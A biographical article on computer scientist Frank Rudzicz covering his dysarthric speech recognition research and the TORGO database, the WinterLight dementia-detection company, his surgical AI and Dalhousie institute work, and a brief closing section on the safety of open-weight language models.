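# Frank Rudzicz: from speech and health AI in Toronto to language-model safety at Dalhousie

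## Training and early work on recognising disordered speech

Frank Rudzicz is a Canadian computer scientist at Dalhousie University in Halifax, Nova Scotia. He lists his research areas as speech, machine learning in health, responsible AI and natural language processing, which uses computers to analyse or produce human language. He first worked on speech recognition for people whose speech is hard to understand, then on detecting dementia from recorded speech. Since 2024 he has also co-written work on how to stop openly released language models from being retrained for harmful uses.

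According to Dalhousie University's *Curriculum vitae*, Rudzicz received a BSc from Concordia University in Montréal in December 2003. His advisor was Sabine Bergler, and his project was on identifying when noun phrases in different documents refer to the same thing. He received an MEng from McGill University in December 2006 under Jeremy Cooperstock, with a thesis on computers that take in language alongside other kinds of input. He completed his PhD in computer science at the University of Toronto under Graeme Hirst in June 2011. He also had early internships at two speech companies, SpeechWorks in Montréal and Scansoft in Boston.

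Rudzicz recalled in Dalhousie University's *Dalhousie's new Killam Memorial Chair plans to put AI to work* (2025) that his advisors steered him towards speech recognition for people with cerebral palsy as a doctoral topic, and that this turned him towards health.

### How a recogniser turned sound into words

Speech recognisers of the 2000s used machine learning. A program set its own numerical parameters from many hours of transcribed recordings, so engineers did not have to write a rule for every sound. Rudzicz's doctoral thesis, *Production knowledge in the recognition of dysarthric speech* (2011), describes the standard design.

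The program first cut a recording into overlapping slices of roughly a fiftieth of a second. It measured how much energy each slice held at different frequencies, on a scale that approximates human hearing, and reduced the slice to a short list of numbers (42 in most of Rudzicz's experiments). It then searched for the word sequence W with the highest value of P(W) × P(X | W), where X is the full series of numbers for the recording. P(W), the language model, is the probability of the words themselves. For example, "recognise speech" is more likely than "wreck a nice beach". P(X | W), the acoustic model, is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound.

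The usual acoustic model was a hidden Markov model. It treats each phoneme, a distinct speech sound such as the /t/ in "ten", as a chain of three states, roughly a beginning, a middle and an end. Each state has a probability of lasting another slice of the recording or moving to the next state. It also has a blend of bell curves that describes the numbers it tends to produce. A search procedure finds the path through the states that best fits the recording, which identifies the phonemes and, from them, the words.

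Dysarthria is speech that weak or poorly controlled muscles make hard to understand, as happens with cerebral palsy, stroke, Parkinson's disease and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). The speaker's command of language is intact, so the language model can in principle stay as it is, but the sounds no longer match the acoustic model's bell curves. In the recordings Rudzicz collected, vowels lasted up to twice as long as usual, /t/ came out as /d/, and consonants at the ends of words went missing. His analysis of the vowels found that speakers with cerebral palsy were nearly as consistent from one utterance to the next as typical speakers, but their different vowels overlapped far more. A program can learn an unusual vowel if the speaker repeats it reliably, but it has much more trouble when two vowels sound alike.

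Rudzicz tested a recogniser trained on readings of the *Wall Street Journal* on Nemours, an existing database of speech from 11 men with dysarthria and one without. It got 84.8% of words right for the man without dysarthria and under 10% for each of the four most severely affected. People with severe dysarthria also have a lot to gain from a working recogniser, because the underlying neurological damage can slow their typing by a factor of 150 to 300 but their speech by a factor of only 10 to 17.

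The obvious way to improve recognition of dysarthric speech is to adjust the recogniser to its user. In *Comparing Speaker-Dependent and Speaker-Adaptive Acoustic Models for Recognizing Dysarthric Speech*, Rudzicz (2007) compared models trained on one person alone with models trained on the general population and then adapted to that person. In the thesis version of this comparison, adaptation removed up to 23.1% of the errors for mildly affected speakers and 4.9% for moderately affected ones, but brought no advantage for severely affected speakers.

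### Recording the tongue and lips

Rudzicz proposed giving the recogniser information about how a speaker produces sound. His motivating example was /m/, /n/ and /ng/, which are almost the same acoustically. Only /m/ requires the lips to close, so a trace of lip opening over time makes it easy to identify. Articulatory data, which are measurements of how the tongue, lips and jaw move, should therefore help most where the sound is most ambiguous. In *Towards a noisy-channel model of dysarthria in speech recognition*, Rudzicz (2010) found that knowing the articulation reduced the entropy of dysarthric sound, a measure of its uncertainty, by 18.3% on average.

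No public database paired such measurements with dysarthric speech, so he and his colleagues made one. TORGO was a joint project of the university's departments of Computer Science and Speech-Language Pathology and the Bloorview children's rehabilitation hospital in Toronto. *The TORGO database of acoustic and articulatory speech from speakers with dysarthria* (Rudzicz, Namasivayam and Wolff, 2011), published online in March 2011 and in print in 2012, described the database when it had seven speakers with dysarthria. The version released on the University of Toronto's site, *The TORGO Database*, has eight, five men and three women with cerebral palsy or ALS. It also includes seven people without dysarthria for comparison. The team recorded the speakers between 2008 and 2010.

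For most sessions the participant sat inside a clear acrylic cube, just over half a metre wide, whose transmitters generated alternating electromagnetic fields. Small coils on the tip, middle and back of the tongue, on the jaw, and around the lips picked up the fields, and the strength of each signal gave the coil's position in three dimensions. Two microphones recorded the sound at the same time. Participants read aloud nonsense syllables, command words such as "up" and "select", word lists from clinical tests and full sentences, and described pictures in their own words. A speech-language pathologist scored each speaker with dysarthria on 28 aspects of motor function, from swallowing to tongue control.

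Taking part was hard work. Gag reflexes and poor control of saliva made it difficult to keep coils on the tongue, and about 12% of the movement data from speakers with dysarthria has no readings for the back of the tongue. These speakers contributed roughly 500 utterances each, while each comparison speaker contributed 1,200.

### What the movement data added

Wearing sensor coils on the tongue is impractical for everyday dictation, so the recogniser had to learn from movement data in training and then work without it. In the standard model, the probability of a sound o in state q is a weighted sum over bell curves, Σ P(m | q) × P(o | m, q), where m is the number of the curve and has no physical meaning. Rudzicz sorted the coil measurements into as many as 16 typical vocal-tract positions and replaced m with a, the number of the position. The coils provide the value of a during training.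 When the recogniser is in use, a is unknown, so the program sums over all its possible values. Fuller versions added the speed and acceleration of the tongue and lips.

He tested the models on speakers from TORGO and Nemours. The figures below are the percentage of time slices to which each model assigned the right phoneme, not word accuracies.

| Model | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
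| Sound only, trained on the speaker alone | 14.1 | 27.8 | 51.6 |
| With articulation, trained on the speaker alone | 16.4 | 31.3 | 54.5 |
| Sound only, trained on typical speech, then retrained on the speaker | 16.8 | 32.1 | 58.9 |
| With articulation, trained on typical speech, then retrained on the speaker | 16.5 | 32.0 | 58.7 |

Adding articulatory data raised accuracy by two to four percentage points when the model was trained on only one speaker. When both models started from typical speech, the sound-only model did very slightly better. Rudzicz concludes that models trained with articulatory data gave the greatest improvement over standard ones, which is fair for the first comparison but too generous for the second. In a separate test in the thesis, giving the recogniser information about which phonemes tend to follow which raised accuracy for severe dysarthria by 3.6 points, while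 adding articulatory data to the same system raised it by only 0.2.

A likely reason the advantage vanished is that the articulatory models had learned typical tongue movements, which are a poor starting point for someone whose tongue moves differently. Rudzicz's follow-up experiment supports this. He computed a statistical mapping from typical speech and movement to dysarthric speech and movement, used it to convert the typical data, and trained on the result. Accuracy on real dysarthric speech reached 74.2%, which he reports as better than any earlier combination. He does not break the results down by severity, so it is unclear how well the method works for people with the most severe dysarthria.

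The later part of the thesis moves from momentary positions to task dynamics, a theory that treats speech as overlapping goal-directed gestures, such as closing the lips. This part includes an algorithm that estimates the positions of the tongue and lips from sound alone.

### TORGO since the thesis

The database has stayed in use longer than the models. It is free for academic use, and the Linguistic Data Consortium also distributes it as the *TORGO Database of Dysarthric Articulation*. Some researchers have returned to the movement data with newer methods. In *Multi-Modal Acoustic-Articulatory Feature Fusion For Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2022), neural networks that combined sound and articulation lowered the word error rate for speakers with dysarthria by up to 4.6 percentage points, which is stronger support for Rudzicz's idea than his own retrained models provided. Other work uses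 only the audio. *Controllable Dysarthric Speech Synthesis with Patient-Specific Conditioning for Speaker-Diverse ASR Augmentation* (2026) used TORGO to generate artificial dysarthric speech as training data, and *SpeechDx* (2026), a benchmark for clinical speech AI, includes the database among its test sets.

Recognition has improved considerably. In *Differentiable and Severity-invariant Discrete Tokens for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) reduced the word error rate on TORGO to 6.38% overall and 9.35% for the severe group. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words actually spoken. They trained their system on two thirds of the dysarthric recordings and tested it on the rest, so the training data included every voice in the test.

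Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight commercial services, as they stood in September 2025, without adapting them to the speaker. For mild dysarthria, the leading services got only 1 to 2% of words wrong, about the same as for typical speech. For severe dysarthria, the best service got 51.8% wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o did worse, at 60.1%, partly because it sometimes switched to other languages; telling it to transcribe word for word in English reduced the error rate to 52.9%. The two studies used different selections of utterances, so the gap between 9% and 52% is only a rough guide, but it is consistent with the thesis. Severe dysarthria differs so much from person to person that a system needs recordings of the individual, which are tiring for that person to provide.

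### Thotra

The last technical chapter of the thesis moves from helping machines understand disordered speech to helping people understand it. Software that can detect a speaker's pronunciation errors can also correct them in a recording before playing it to a listener. *Adjusting dysarthric speech signals to be more intelligible* (Rudzicz, 2012) describes a system that removes repeated sounds, inserts missing ones and corrects consonants that the speaker has wrongly voiced. Rudzicz founded a Toronto company, Thotra, to sell this kind of technology.

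Rudzicz's software appealed because it would let users keep their own voice. He told Barss, in *Word Perfect*, that communication devices usually sound robotic, whereas his software preserved tone, including sarcasm. Barss credits it with "nearly complete comprehension", which goes well beyond the published measurements. According to Speech Technology's *Overcoming Accents and Speech Irregularities*, correcting pronunciation errors raised the share of speech that listeners recognised from 21.6% to 41.2%, a substantial gain that still left more than half unrecognised.

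Rudzicz was also looking for a larger market. He told Barss that softening accents for call centres in India, Mexico and the Philippines could be a huge one, though he was most excited about using the software to help people with cerebral palsy and ALS. By October 2013, the software was being publicly promoted for changing accents. TIAP's *Thotra receives National Post and Hindustan Times coverage for speech transformation technology* (2013) presents it as a tool for call centres and transcription services, with a demonstration on Colin Firth's lines from *The King's Speech*.

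Thotra's fate is unclear. Dalhousie University lists two start-up grants for the company, of $40,000 and $30,000, but no sale or closure, although it names the buyers of two other firms that Rudzicz advised.

Rudzicz continued to work on health, and told Dalhousie University in 2025 that his motive was "to make a real impact in people's lives and do good". His move from cerebral palsy to dementia began with his postdoctoral project, which Mitacs describes in *Prosthetic Communication software for individuals with special needs*. He worked with Alex Mihailidis at Toronto and the assistive-software company Quillsoft on COACH, a system that supports older adults with conditions such as dementia at home. He planned to add speech recognition for unusual voices so that COACH could converse with them and respond in an emergency.

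## Detecting dementia from speech and founding WinterLight Labs

Rudzicz held two posts in Toronto while working on dementia. His main job was as a scientist at the Toronto Rehabilitation Institute, part of the city's University Health Network, where he researched computational linguistics and AI and could get clinical advice and data from hospital colleagues. He was also a status professor of computer science at the University of Toronto, meaning that his main employer was another institution, and through this appointment he worked with graduate students. Two of them, Kathleen (Katie) Fraser and Maria Yancheva, did much of the research on dementia.

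Rudzicz said in U of T News' *What does speech reveal about our health?* that the work started mainly with Fraser, who was using machine learning to study aphasia, a loss of the ability to produce or understand language. The group then turned to Alzheimer's disease because it was becoming more common and people at risk needed monitoring. He later told Dalhousie University that he also wanted to save clinicians and patients time by replacing a 15-minute paper test with a 40-second recording.

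### From a picture description to an estimate

A speech biomarker is a measurable property of speech, such as pause length or vocabulary, that is a sign of a health condition. Besides causing memory loss, Alzheimer's disease makes words harder to find, and people often use vague ones instead. In *Linguistic Features Identify Alzheimer’s Disease in Narrative Speech* (2016), Fraser, Meltzer and Rudzicz tried to detect such changes automatically.

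Their recordings came from a standard clinical task in which an examiner shows the participant the "Cookie Theft" picture and asks for a description of everything going on. In the picture, a woman stands at an overflowing sink while children steal cookies behind her. *Beyond Individual Features* explains that the task is popular because people speak fairly naturally but all talk about the same things, which makes what they say easy to compare. The descriptions averaged a little over 100 words.

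In this study, people then transcribed the speech by hand, although the aim was a fully automatic system. The program counted and removed every "um" and "uh" but left repetitions and wrong words in place.

The program then turned each recording and transcript into 370 numbers, called features. One feature reflected pauses by measuring the share of time the person was making any sound. For vocabulary, the program measured how long and how common the words were, and divided the number of different words by the total number of words. It also checked whether the speaker had mentioned each expected item in the picture, counting "boy", "son" or "brother" as a mention of the boy.

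For grammar, existing software labelled each word's part of speech and worked out the structure of each sentence. The program could then count constructions such as noun phrases that consist of a single pronoun. For example, Rudzicz said in *Start-up Sifts through Speech for Signs of Decline* (Morris, 2016) that someone with early dementia might say "she is washing dishes" where another person would say "the mother is washing dishes". The voice features summarised the same kind of frequency measurements that the speech recogniser in his thesis used.

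Finally, a classifier combined the features into one estimate. Fraser and her colleagues used logistic regression, which in its simplest form multiplies each feature x by a weight b and adds up the results:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

P(Alzheimer's) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The second line converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The program learns the weights from recordings of people whose diagnosis is known.

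### What the study found

The data came from DementiaBank, a collection that researchers at the University of Pittsburgh recorded between 1983 and 1988. Fraser and colleagues used 240 recordings of 167 people with possible or probable Alzheimer's disease and 233 recordings of 97 people without it. They divided the data into ten parts, trained the classifier on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part. No speaker appeared in both the training and the test data.

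In each round they ranked the features by how strongly they correlated with the diagnosis in the training data. With the top 35 features, the classifier was right 81.92% of the time. With all 370, it was right 58.51% of the time, not much better than the 51% it would have scored by labeling everyone a patient. When there are hundreds of features and only a few hundred recordings, some features will match the diagnosis by chance, and the classifier learns these matches along with the real signs. The 81.92% is also a slight overestimate, because it is the best result from trying different numbers of features.

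These were some of the most informative features. A positive correlation means that the feature was higher in people with Alzheimer's disease.

| Feature | Correlation with diagnosis |
| --- | --- |
| Average word length | −0.41 |
| Words not in the dictionary | 0.38 |
| Noun phrases consisting of one pronoun | 0.37 |
| Ratio of pronouns to nouns | 0.35 |
| How common the words are | 0.34 |
| Mentions of the window | −0.32 |
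| Use of the word "mother" | −0.32 |
| Share of time spent making sound | −0.21 |

No single feature comes close to separating the groups, so the classifier needs several. The team also ran a factor analysis, which groups measurements that tend to rise and fall together. It produced four factors: word choice, the sound of the voice, grammar, and how much of the picture the speaker described. Among healthy speakers, problems with word choice and problems with grammar went together to some extent (a correlation of 0.42), but among patients the link was much weaker (0.19). So Alzheimer's disease does not seem to impair everyone's language in the same way. The researchers suggest that it damages different parts of the brain's cortex in different people, but they had no brain scans to test this.

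### Founding the company

Liam Kaufman had studied eye movements in people with Alzheimer's disease for a master's degree in medical science, and had a second degree in computer science. He had also founded and sold a small software company. According to the University of Toronto's *Liam Kaufman's path from U of T to neuroscience entrepreneurship* (2026), he met Rudzicz in 2015, saw commercial potential in the research and left his job. He, Rudzicz, Fraser and Yancheva started WinterLight Labs that September, a month after the journal accepted the Alzheimer's study.

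Kaufman became chief executive. Fraser had identified many of the speech and language markers and completed a doctoral thesis on the subject in 2016. Yancheva worked on the meanings and topics in people's speech and on how their language changes over time. Rudzicz had supervised the research. The university's commercialisation office had helped with his previous start-up, and he used that experience to get the intellectual property transferred to the company.

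The first product was a tablet test that recorded one to five minutes of speech and measured more than 400 features. Kaufman told U of T News that the plan was to measure speech, then diagnose dementia, then predict it. The first stage was useful on its own because the software would automatically transcribe and score a two-minute picture description, which could take a speech-language pathologist half an hour. Care homes in Ontario were already trying the test, and Kaufman expected a version for diagnosis within about a year.

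### How accurate was it?

Public accuracy figures for the company's software were higher than the 81% in the peer-reviewed study. In 2017 AGE-WELL, a Canadian research network that supported the company, reported that the software could identify Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease and aphasia with 85% to 100% accuracy in the laboratory, but it gave no study or sample size for that range. Kaufman told U of T News that the team had reached 90% for dementia. In the same interview, Rudzicz called 81% "our most conservative baseline".

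A score of 100% should arouse suspicion. Rudzicz recalled that autopsies confirm only about 86% of Alzheimer's diagnoses, so a program that matched every diagnosis would also reproduce the mistaken ones.

Small studies often produce high scores. Fraser and colleagues cite a study of 8 patients and 16 healthy people that reached 87.5% accuracy, and another with nine people in each group that reached 88%. Their own study had more than ten times as many people as either and scored lower. With 24 people, 87.5% means 21 were classified correctly, which is compatible with a true accuracy from about 69% to 96%. Researchers who try several methods on so few people and report the best result will tend to report a score near the top of such a range.

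Uniform data causes a different problem, which a larger sample of the same kind does not solve. Everyone in the Pittsburgh collection described the same picture, so a classifier can learn that healthy people mention the window, which does not help when people describe a different picture. The healthy group was also younger (65 on average, against 72) and had more years of education, and both differences affect how people talk. Some of the classifier's accuracy may have come from detecting age or schooling.

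The patients were also fairly easy to tell from healthy people. They averaged 18.5 out of 30 on a common test of mental function, while the healthy group averaged 29.1. In an earlier study that Fraser and her colleagues cite, a program distinguished severe Alzheimer's disease from healthy speech with 94.5% accuracy, but mild disease with only 75.3%. WinterLight most wanted to find early cases, where such tests are least accurate.

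The comparison also did not include many of the other conditions that a doctor has to rule out. Corcoran, a psychosis researcher, pointed out in Psychiatric News' *Automated Speech Analysis May Identify People With Alzheimer’s Disease* that schizophrenia affects word meaning and grammar in similar ways.

A positive result would also be less reliable in screening than in the study, because about half of the study's recordings came from patients, while most people screened are healthy. Suppose that a test is right for 82% of patients and 82% of healthy people, and that 50 out of 1,000 people screened have dementia. The test would detect 41 of the 50 but also flag 171 healthy people, so about four out of five positive results would be wrong.

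Rudzicz returned to the problem with Behrad Taghibeyglou in *Who needs context? Classical techniques for Alzheimer's disease detection* (2023). They used Cookie Theft descriptions from 108 people, and this time the two groups were matched for age and sex. Their model was based on Word2Vec, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, learned from the words that usually appear near it. They compared it with versions of BERT, a much larger language model that adjusts each word's numbers to the sentence around it. They fine-tuned BERT, training it further on the new transcripts. The simple model beat BERT and some of the best systems in earlier papers.

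A likely reason is that BERT has over a hundred million adjustable parameters, and 108 short descriptions are too few to adjust them reliably. Vector Institute's *Unveiling Alzheimer’s* describes a later paper, co-written by Rudzicz, that also challenges the assumption that models which use context are better at this task. But each participant in a sample of 108 accounts for almost a percentage point, so the result supports avoiding needless complexity more than it supports any particular model.

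Larger and more varied speech collections would help most. According to Alzforum's *The Rain in Spain*, the Alzheimer's Drug Discovery Foundation planned a database of speech, test scores, brain scans and other biological measurements from 3,000 people at six research centres. But the shortage remains. *Speech based digital cognitive assessment for clinical trials* (2026), which evaluates a different speech test, describes validation in real-world populations as limited.

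### From screening to drug trials

When the Alzheimer's study came out, Rudzicz presented the method as a cheaper and easier way to do "initial dementia screening", in the words of Neuroscience News' *Alzheimer’s Accurately Detected By Computerized Language Analysis*. But the company's main market turned out to be drug companies, which wanted to recruit patients earlier and measure whether a treatment was working. One of the university's start-up programmes introduced WinterLight to them.

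The technology is better suited to drug trials than to screening. Researchers running a trial already know who has the disease and need to find out whether each person is getting worse. They can compare people with their own earlier recordings, which avoids much of the problem caused by differences in age and education. An error also affects an average across the trial rather than one person's diagnosis.

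The best-documented example is Tauriel, a trial by the drug company Genentech of semorinemab, an antibody meant to slow Alzheimer's disease. WinterLight analysed recordings of interviews that clinicians were already conducting with 101 patients in the early stages of the disease. The two companies looked for aspects of speech that changed over 18 months and combined them into a single score. According to MedTech Dive, they claimed the score was about as sensitive as the usual tests but cautioned that it needed further validation. That caution was warranted because they had used the trial's own recordings to decide what to measure. *Automated detection of progressive speech changes in early Alzheimer's disease* (Robin, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is the peer-reviewed account of the work, and every author lists an affiliation with WinterLight or Genentech.

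### The sale and what followed

In January 2023 Cambridge Cognition, a British company that sells computerised tests of memory and thinking, bought WinterLight for £7.0 million, paying £3.0 million in cash and £4.0 million in its own shares. Cambridge Cognition's *Acquisition of Winterlight Labs Inc* (2023) reports that WinterLight had 28 staff and more than 20 customers, including five of the ten largest life sciences companies. It had revenue of £1.0 million in 2022 and a loss of £2.1 million before tax.

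The timing was poor. Kaufman, who stayed on as an executive, recalled that biotechnology funding dropped and studies slowed in 2023 and 2024. Cambridge Cognition had hoped WinterLight would add more than £2.0 million to its 2023 revenue. Its total revenue rose by only £0.9 million, to £13.5 million, according to its *Preliminary unaudited results for the year ended 31 December 2023* (2024), so either WinterLight fell short or the older business shrank. By 2025 revenue had fallen to about £9.4 million.

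The shares fell too. WinterLight's owners had received theirs at 116.09 pence each, and by April 2026 the price was 40 pence, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *Cambridge Cognition reports return to growth in new sales orders*. At that price, the £4.0 million portion paid in shares would have been worth about £1.4 million.

Cambridge Cognition's business has since picked up. Its new orders rose by 73% in 2025, to £12.8 million (*Trading update for the year ended 31 December 2025*, 2026). In the first half of 2026 its revenue grew by 16% to £5.0 million, and in July it paid off its remaining debt (*Interim Results*). These figures cover the whole company, which still sells the speech tests under the Winterlight name.

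Kaufman told the University of Toronto in March 2026 that the technology was in many trials, covered nine or ten languages, and had expanded from Alzheimer's disease to schizophrenia and depression. Cambridge Cognition (2025) also launched a voice tool that identifies people enrolled in several trials at once.

The original goal, diagnosis in ordinary clinics, remains further off. In October 2026 Cambridge Cognition joined a study of 500 people in London that aims to diagnose Alzheimer's disease earlier in general practice, but the study combines blood tests with the company's CANTAB tests, a separate product line from WinterLight. Later in 2026 the company opened the WinterLight test to academic researchers, partly to speed up independent validation. Cambridge Cognition's *Launch of Winterlight speech assessmt for academia* mentions a project on automatic speech recognition, a step done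 by human typists in the original study.

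## Research chairs, hospital work and the move to Dalhousie

While WinterLight was looking for a market, Rudzicz took up two posts that were part of a national effort to keep AI researchers in Canada. He joined the faculty of the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto that the University of Toronto, two levels of government and industry set up in 2017. He also became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a post named after the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Each chair comes with five years of research funding, and its holder works at Vector, Mila in Montréal or Amii in Edmonton.

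CIFAR's *Frank Rudzicz* dates his appointment to 2017 and its renewal to 2023. But the University of Toronto's *Four U of T computer science researchers named CIFAR AI Chairs* dates the announcement of the first group of chairs to 2018. His appointment may have formally started in 2017.

### Into the operating room

Rudzicz also moved from rehabilitation into surgery. He became a scientist at a surgical safety centre in the Li Ka Shing Knowledge Institute of St Michael's Hospital, Toronto. According to the University of Toronto's *Frank Rudzicz*, he was also director of AI at the company Surgical Safety Technologies. He kept his status appointment in computer science, by then as an associate professor, and held a second one in laboratory medicine and pathobiology.

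Dalhousie University's *CV* for Rudzicz lists $120,000 from Canada's science and engineering research council and $115,000 from a Korean research institute, both for machine learning in surgical safety. Mitacs, which had also funded his postdoctoral project, provided a further $90,000 to study "focus, performance, and the medical record" in the operating room.

In 2020 Khalid, Goldenberg, Grantcharov, Taati and Rudzicz published an evaluation in *JAMA Network Open* of deep-learning models (neural networks with many layers) for identifying surgical actions and measuring performance. Whether a surgeon is tying a knot is easier to check than how well the surgeon ties it, which is a matter of judgement. If two experienced surgeons would score the same work differently, a model's score cannot match both.

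Surgeons also need to be able to trust a program quickly if it advises them during an operation. In 2019, Gordon, Grantcharov and Rudzicz wrote in *JAMA Surgery* about using explainable AI, which gives people understandable reasons for its output, during operations. Rudzicz also spoke about the subject to surgeons, insurers and engineers. Dalhousie University's *Talks + Media* lists more than a dozen of his talks on AI in surgery from 2019 to 2022, several of them titled "The allegory of the OR".

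His other health research in these years relied mostly on text. He worked with Jeblee, his former doctoral advisor Hirst, and others on determining causes of death from verbal autopsies, which are interviews with people who knew the deceased, used where no doctor has certified the death. He also worked with Hirst and two researchers named Abdalla on how clinical notes could be made more private using word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in models like Word2Vec.

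Much medical AI never gets past the research stage. Rudzicz addressed this problem in a 2019 paper with Shaw, Jamieson and Goldfarb, "Artificial intelligence and the implementation challenge", in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. He later gave an example from Ontario, where he said family medicine and acute care data often sit in two separate systems. A model needs both to predict patients' long-term outcomes, because hospital records cover the admission, while much of what happens over the following years appears only in the family doctor's files.

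### The move to Halifax

Rudzicz was teaching at Dalhousie by the spring of 2023, initially as an associate professor. He remained on Vector's faculty and kept his status appointment in Toronto. The sale of WinterLight had closed that January.

Rudzicz told Dalhousie University in 2025 that he came partly because of Nova Scotia's size, which meant "we have more of an opportunity to get things done". He had also found more room for collaboration there than in Ontario. Another reason was the province's plan for a single electronic health record, which he saw as a chance to bring together the data that Ontario kept apart. He believed Nova Scotia could lead on "actionable deployments" of AI in health care.

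The province is introducing the shared record in stages. In 2023 it signed a 10-year, $365 million contract with Oracle Health Canada to build and run the system, called One Person One Record. IWK Health, the women's and children's hospital in Halifax, began using it in December 2025. Hospitals in and around Halifax followed on 9 May 2026, according to the Government of Nova Scotia's *One Person One Record to Launch Across Central Health Zone* (2026). The rest of the province was due to start on 14 November. The finished system is meant to replace or connect more than 50 others and serve over 26,000 health workers.

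But the system does not combine hospital and family medicine records, which is what Rudzicz most wanted. In *Nova Scotia's new health information system*, Nova Scotia Health tells patients that their family doctors will not be using it. Hospital records are coming together, but family medicine stays on separate software, much as he described in Ontario. Researchers may still be able to link the two sets of data, but that would be a further project. The province argues that the system will bring fewer duplicate tests, faster decisions and more accurate care, and does not mention AI.

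Nova Scotia is piloting an AI scribe, software that drafts appointment notes, with a limited number of family doctors and nurse practitioners. According to Nova Scotia Health's *AI Scribe Pilot Program*, participants get a free licence for a product from Mikata Health. In return, they must complete training, use the scribe at least 10 times a month and help evaluate it.

Rudzicz's research comes closest to a local deployment in a study of the practical and ethical side of AI-supported charting in primary care. Mathew Grandy leads the study, which is funded by a $99,942 grant from Nova Scotia Health, and Rudzicz is a co-investigator. Rudzicz had earlier led a $100,000 project on automating work in family medicine. His list of media appearances includes a CBC News story from January 2026. According to its headline, doctors welcomed the note-taking tool and an expert called public transparency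 important.

So far, this falls short of what he hoped for. The scribe is a commercial product, and there is no public evidence that the province's hospitals routinely use a model from his own group. But three years is a short time for medical software, and the main Halifax hospitals got the shared record only this May.

He has continued to work on speech as a sign of illness. He is a co-investigator on a project, led by Rudolf Uher with about $1 million in federal funding, to identify young people at risk of major depression from their own and their parents' speech. He is also a co-investigator on a US$13.8 million National Institutes of Health project, led by Yael Bensoussan, to build an ethically sourced database of voice recordings for medical research. A shortage of such data limited the dementia work.

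### A new institute

Dalhousie has since made Rudzicz a full professor. It also gave him a Killam Memorial Chair, which it reserves for a small number of leading researchers. The chair runs from 2025 to 2029 and is worth $805,000. By the time he received it, he was planning a new AI research centre.

Rudzicz wanted the centre partly to give Atlantic Canada a bigger role in the national AI strategy. The three institutes that host CIFAR chairs are in Ontario, Québec and Alberta. He said the region needed "a lightning rod that everyone can see" so that people would know they could do AI there. He intended to borrow from Vector's model, and a sold-out AI conference he chaired at Dalhousie in May 2024 encouraged him to think there was enough interest.

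The Atlantic AI Institute opened in August 2026 with Rudzicz as director. According to Dalhousie University's *Dalhousie launches Atlantic AI Institute to help shape responsible AI* (2026), it has about 50 core members from 10 faculties and units, who work with more than 100 students and postdoctoral researchers. It builds on the university's Institute for Big Data Analytics, which Stan Matwin led from 2013 and Rudzicz later ran as interim director. Rudzicz said Dalhousie needed a more modern focus on AI, wider participation across the campus and a more sustainable way of operating.

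The institute is supposed to assemble teams for problems too large for one laboratory, create courses and short professional qualifications, and work with industry and governments. At the launch, Rudzicz asked whether Atlantic Canada would "merely adopt systems and decisions developed elsewhere" or help to design, evaluate and govern them. The question applies to health care, where outside companies supply both Nova Scotia's shared health record and the AI scribe in its pilot.

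Many people at Dalhousie joined the institute, but it is too early to tell how much new research or money it will bring in.

### Standards and advice to government

Rudzicz has also worked on the rules for AI, mostly through committees. SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, writes technical standards for AI. Countries take part through national "mirror" committees, which settle their country's position on each draft. Rudzicz was the first chair of Canada's mirror committee, under the Standards Council of Canada, and has also served as its vice-chair. Such standards are generally voluntary, but governments can write them into law and buyers can require them in contracts.

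Much of his other advisory work concerns medicine. He has been an ad hoc member of two Health Canada advisory committees, on digital health technologies and on AI in health, and an expert member of a task force on AI at the Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Canada. In June 2025 he spoke to a federal, provincial and territorial working group on AI for health. He is also a core expert in CIFAR's AI Insights for Policymakers Program, which connects public officials with AI researchers.

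### What he has said in public

Rudzicz's public comments on AI are mostly hopeful. He accepts that people should proceed with caution, but in 2025 he gave more emphasis to the good AI could do in health care. He said research should have a "direct impact" on the people who need it most, and wanted researchers to work with local businesses, health-care providers and policymakers to achieve this.

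At a public meeting in Halifax in February 2026, Rudzicz urged people to look past the news coverage and learn what AI is really about. Dalhousie University's *Dalhousie experts push for AI optimism at Halifax town hall* (2026) quotes him as saying that local talent and ecosystems would be "the way we survive this phase". He made a similar point about education that July, when CBC News covered the AI degrees that Dalhousie and the University of New Brunswick were developing. He saw an opportunity for all four Atlantic provinces to "get ahead of the curve", as quoted in Academica's *A look at the AI programs being launched by Atlantic postsecondary institutions*.

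These comments are more about who should take part in decisions on AI than particular laws. At the institute's launch, he said it needed the people it hoped to bring in to provide "leadership, not merely their participation", and he wanted their perspectives included from the start.

Local news outlets now consult Rudzicz on subjects well outside medicine. For September 2026 alone, his *Building responsible AI for public benefit* lists two CBC Radio appearances, a CBC television report on data centres in New Brunswick, and a *Chronicle Herald* article about his ideas for easing Halifax's traffic, such as gateway hubs and shared parking.

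His talks to specialists have dealt more directly with harm. In 2019 he spoke at the University of Toronto's Munk School on taking responsibility for responsible AI, in a talk called "Don't drink the Kool-Aid (just sip it)". The titles of two later talks play on *primum non nocere*, the medical maxim "first, do no harm". His talk at a workshop on responsible language models in Vancouver in February 2024 was called "Quis custodiet ipsos custodes?" ("Who will guard the guards themselves?"), a line from Juvenal.

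## Work on protecting open language models from harmful fine-tuning

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can run and alter by downloading its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Meta's Llama models are well-known examples. Openness helps research. For example, the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 let outsiders study the safety of a system close to the state of the art, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Rudzicz is one of the paper's 22 authors.

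A developer that releases a model's weights also gives up control of the model. It cannot recall copies that people have downloaded, and users can switch off any filter that comes with them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, ban users and withdraw a faulty version, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

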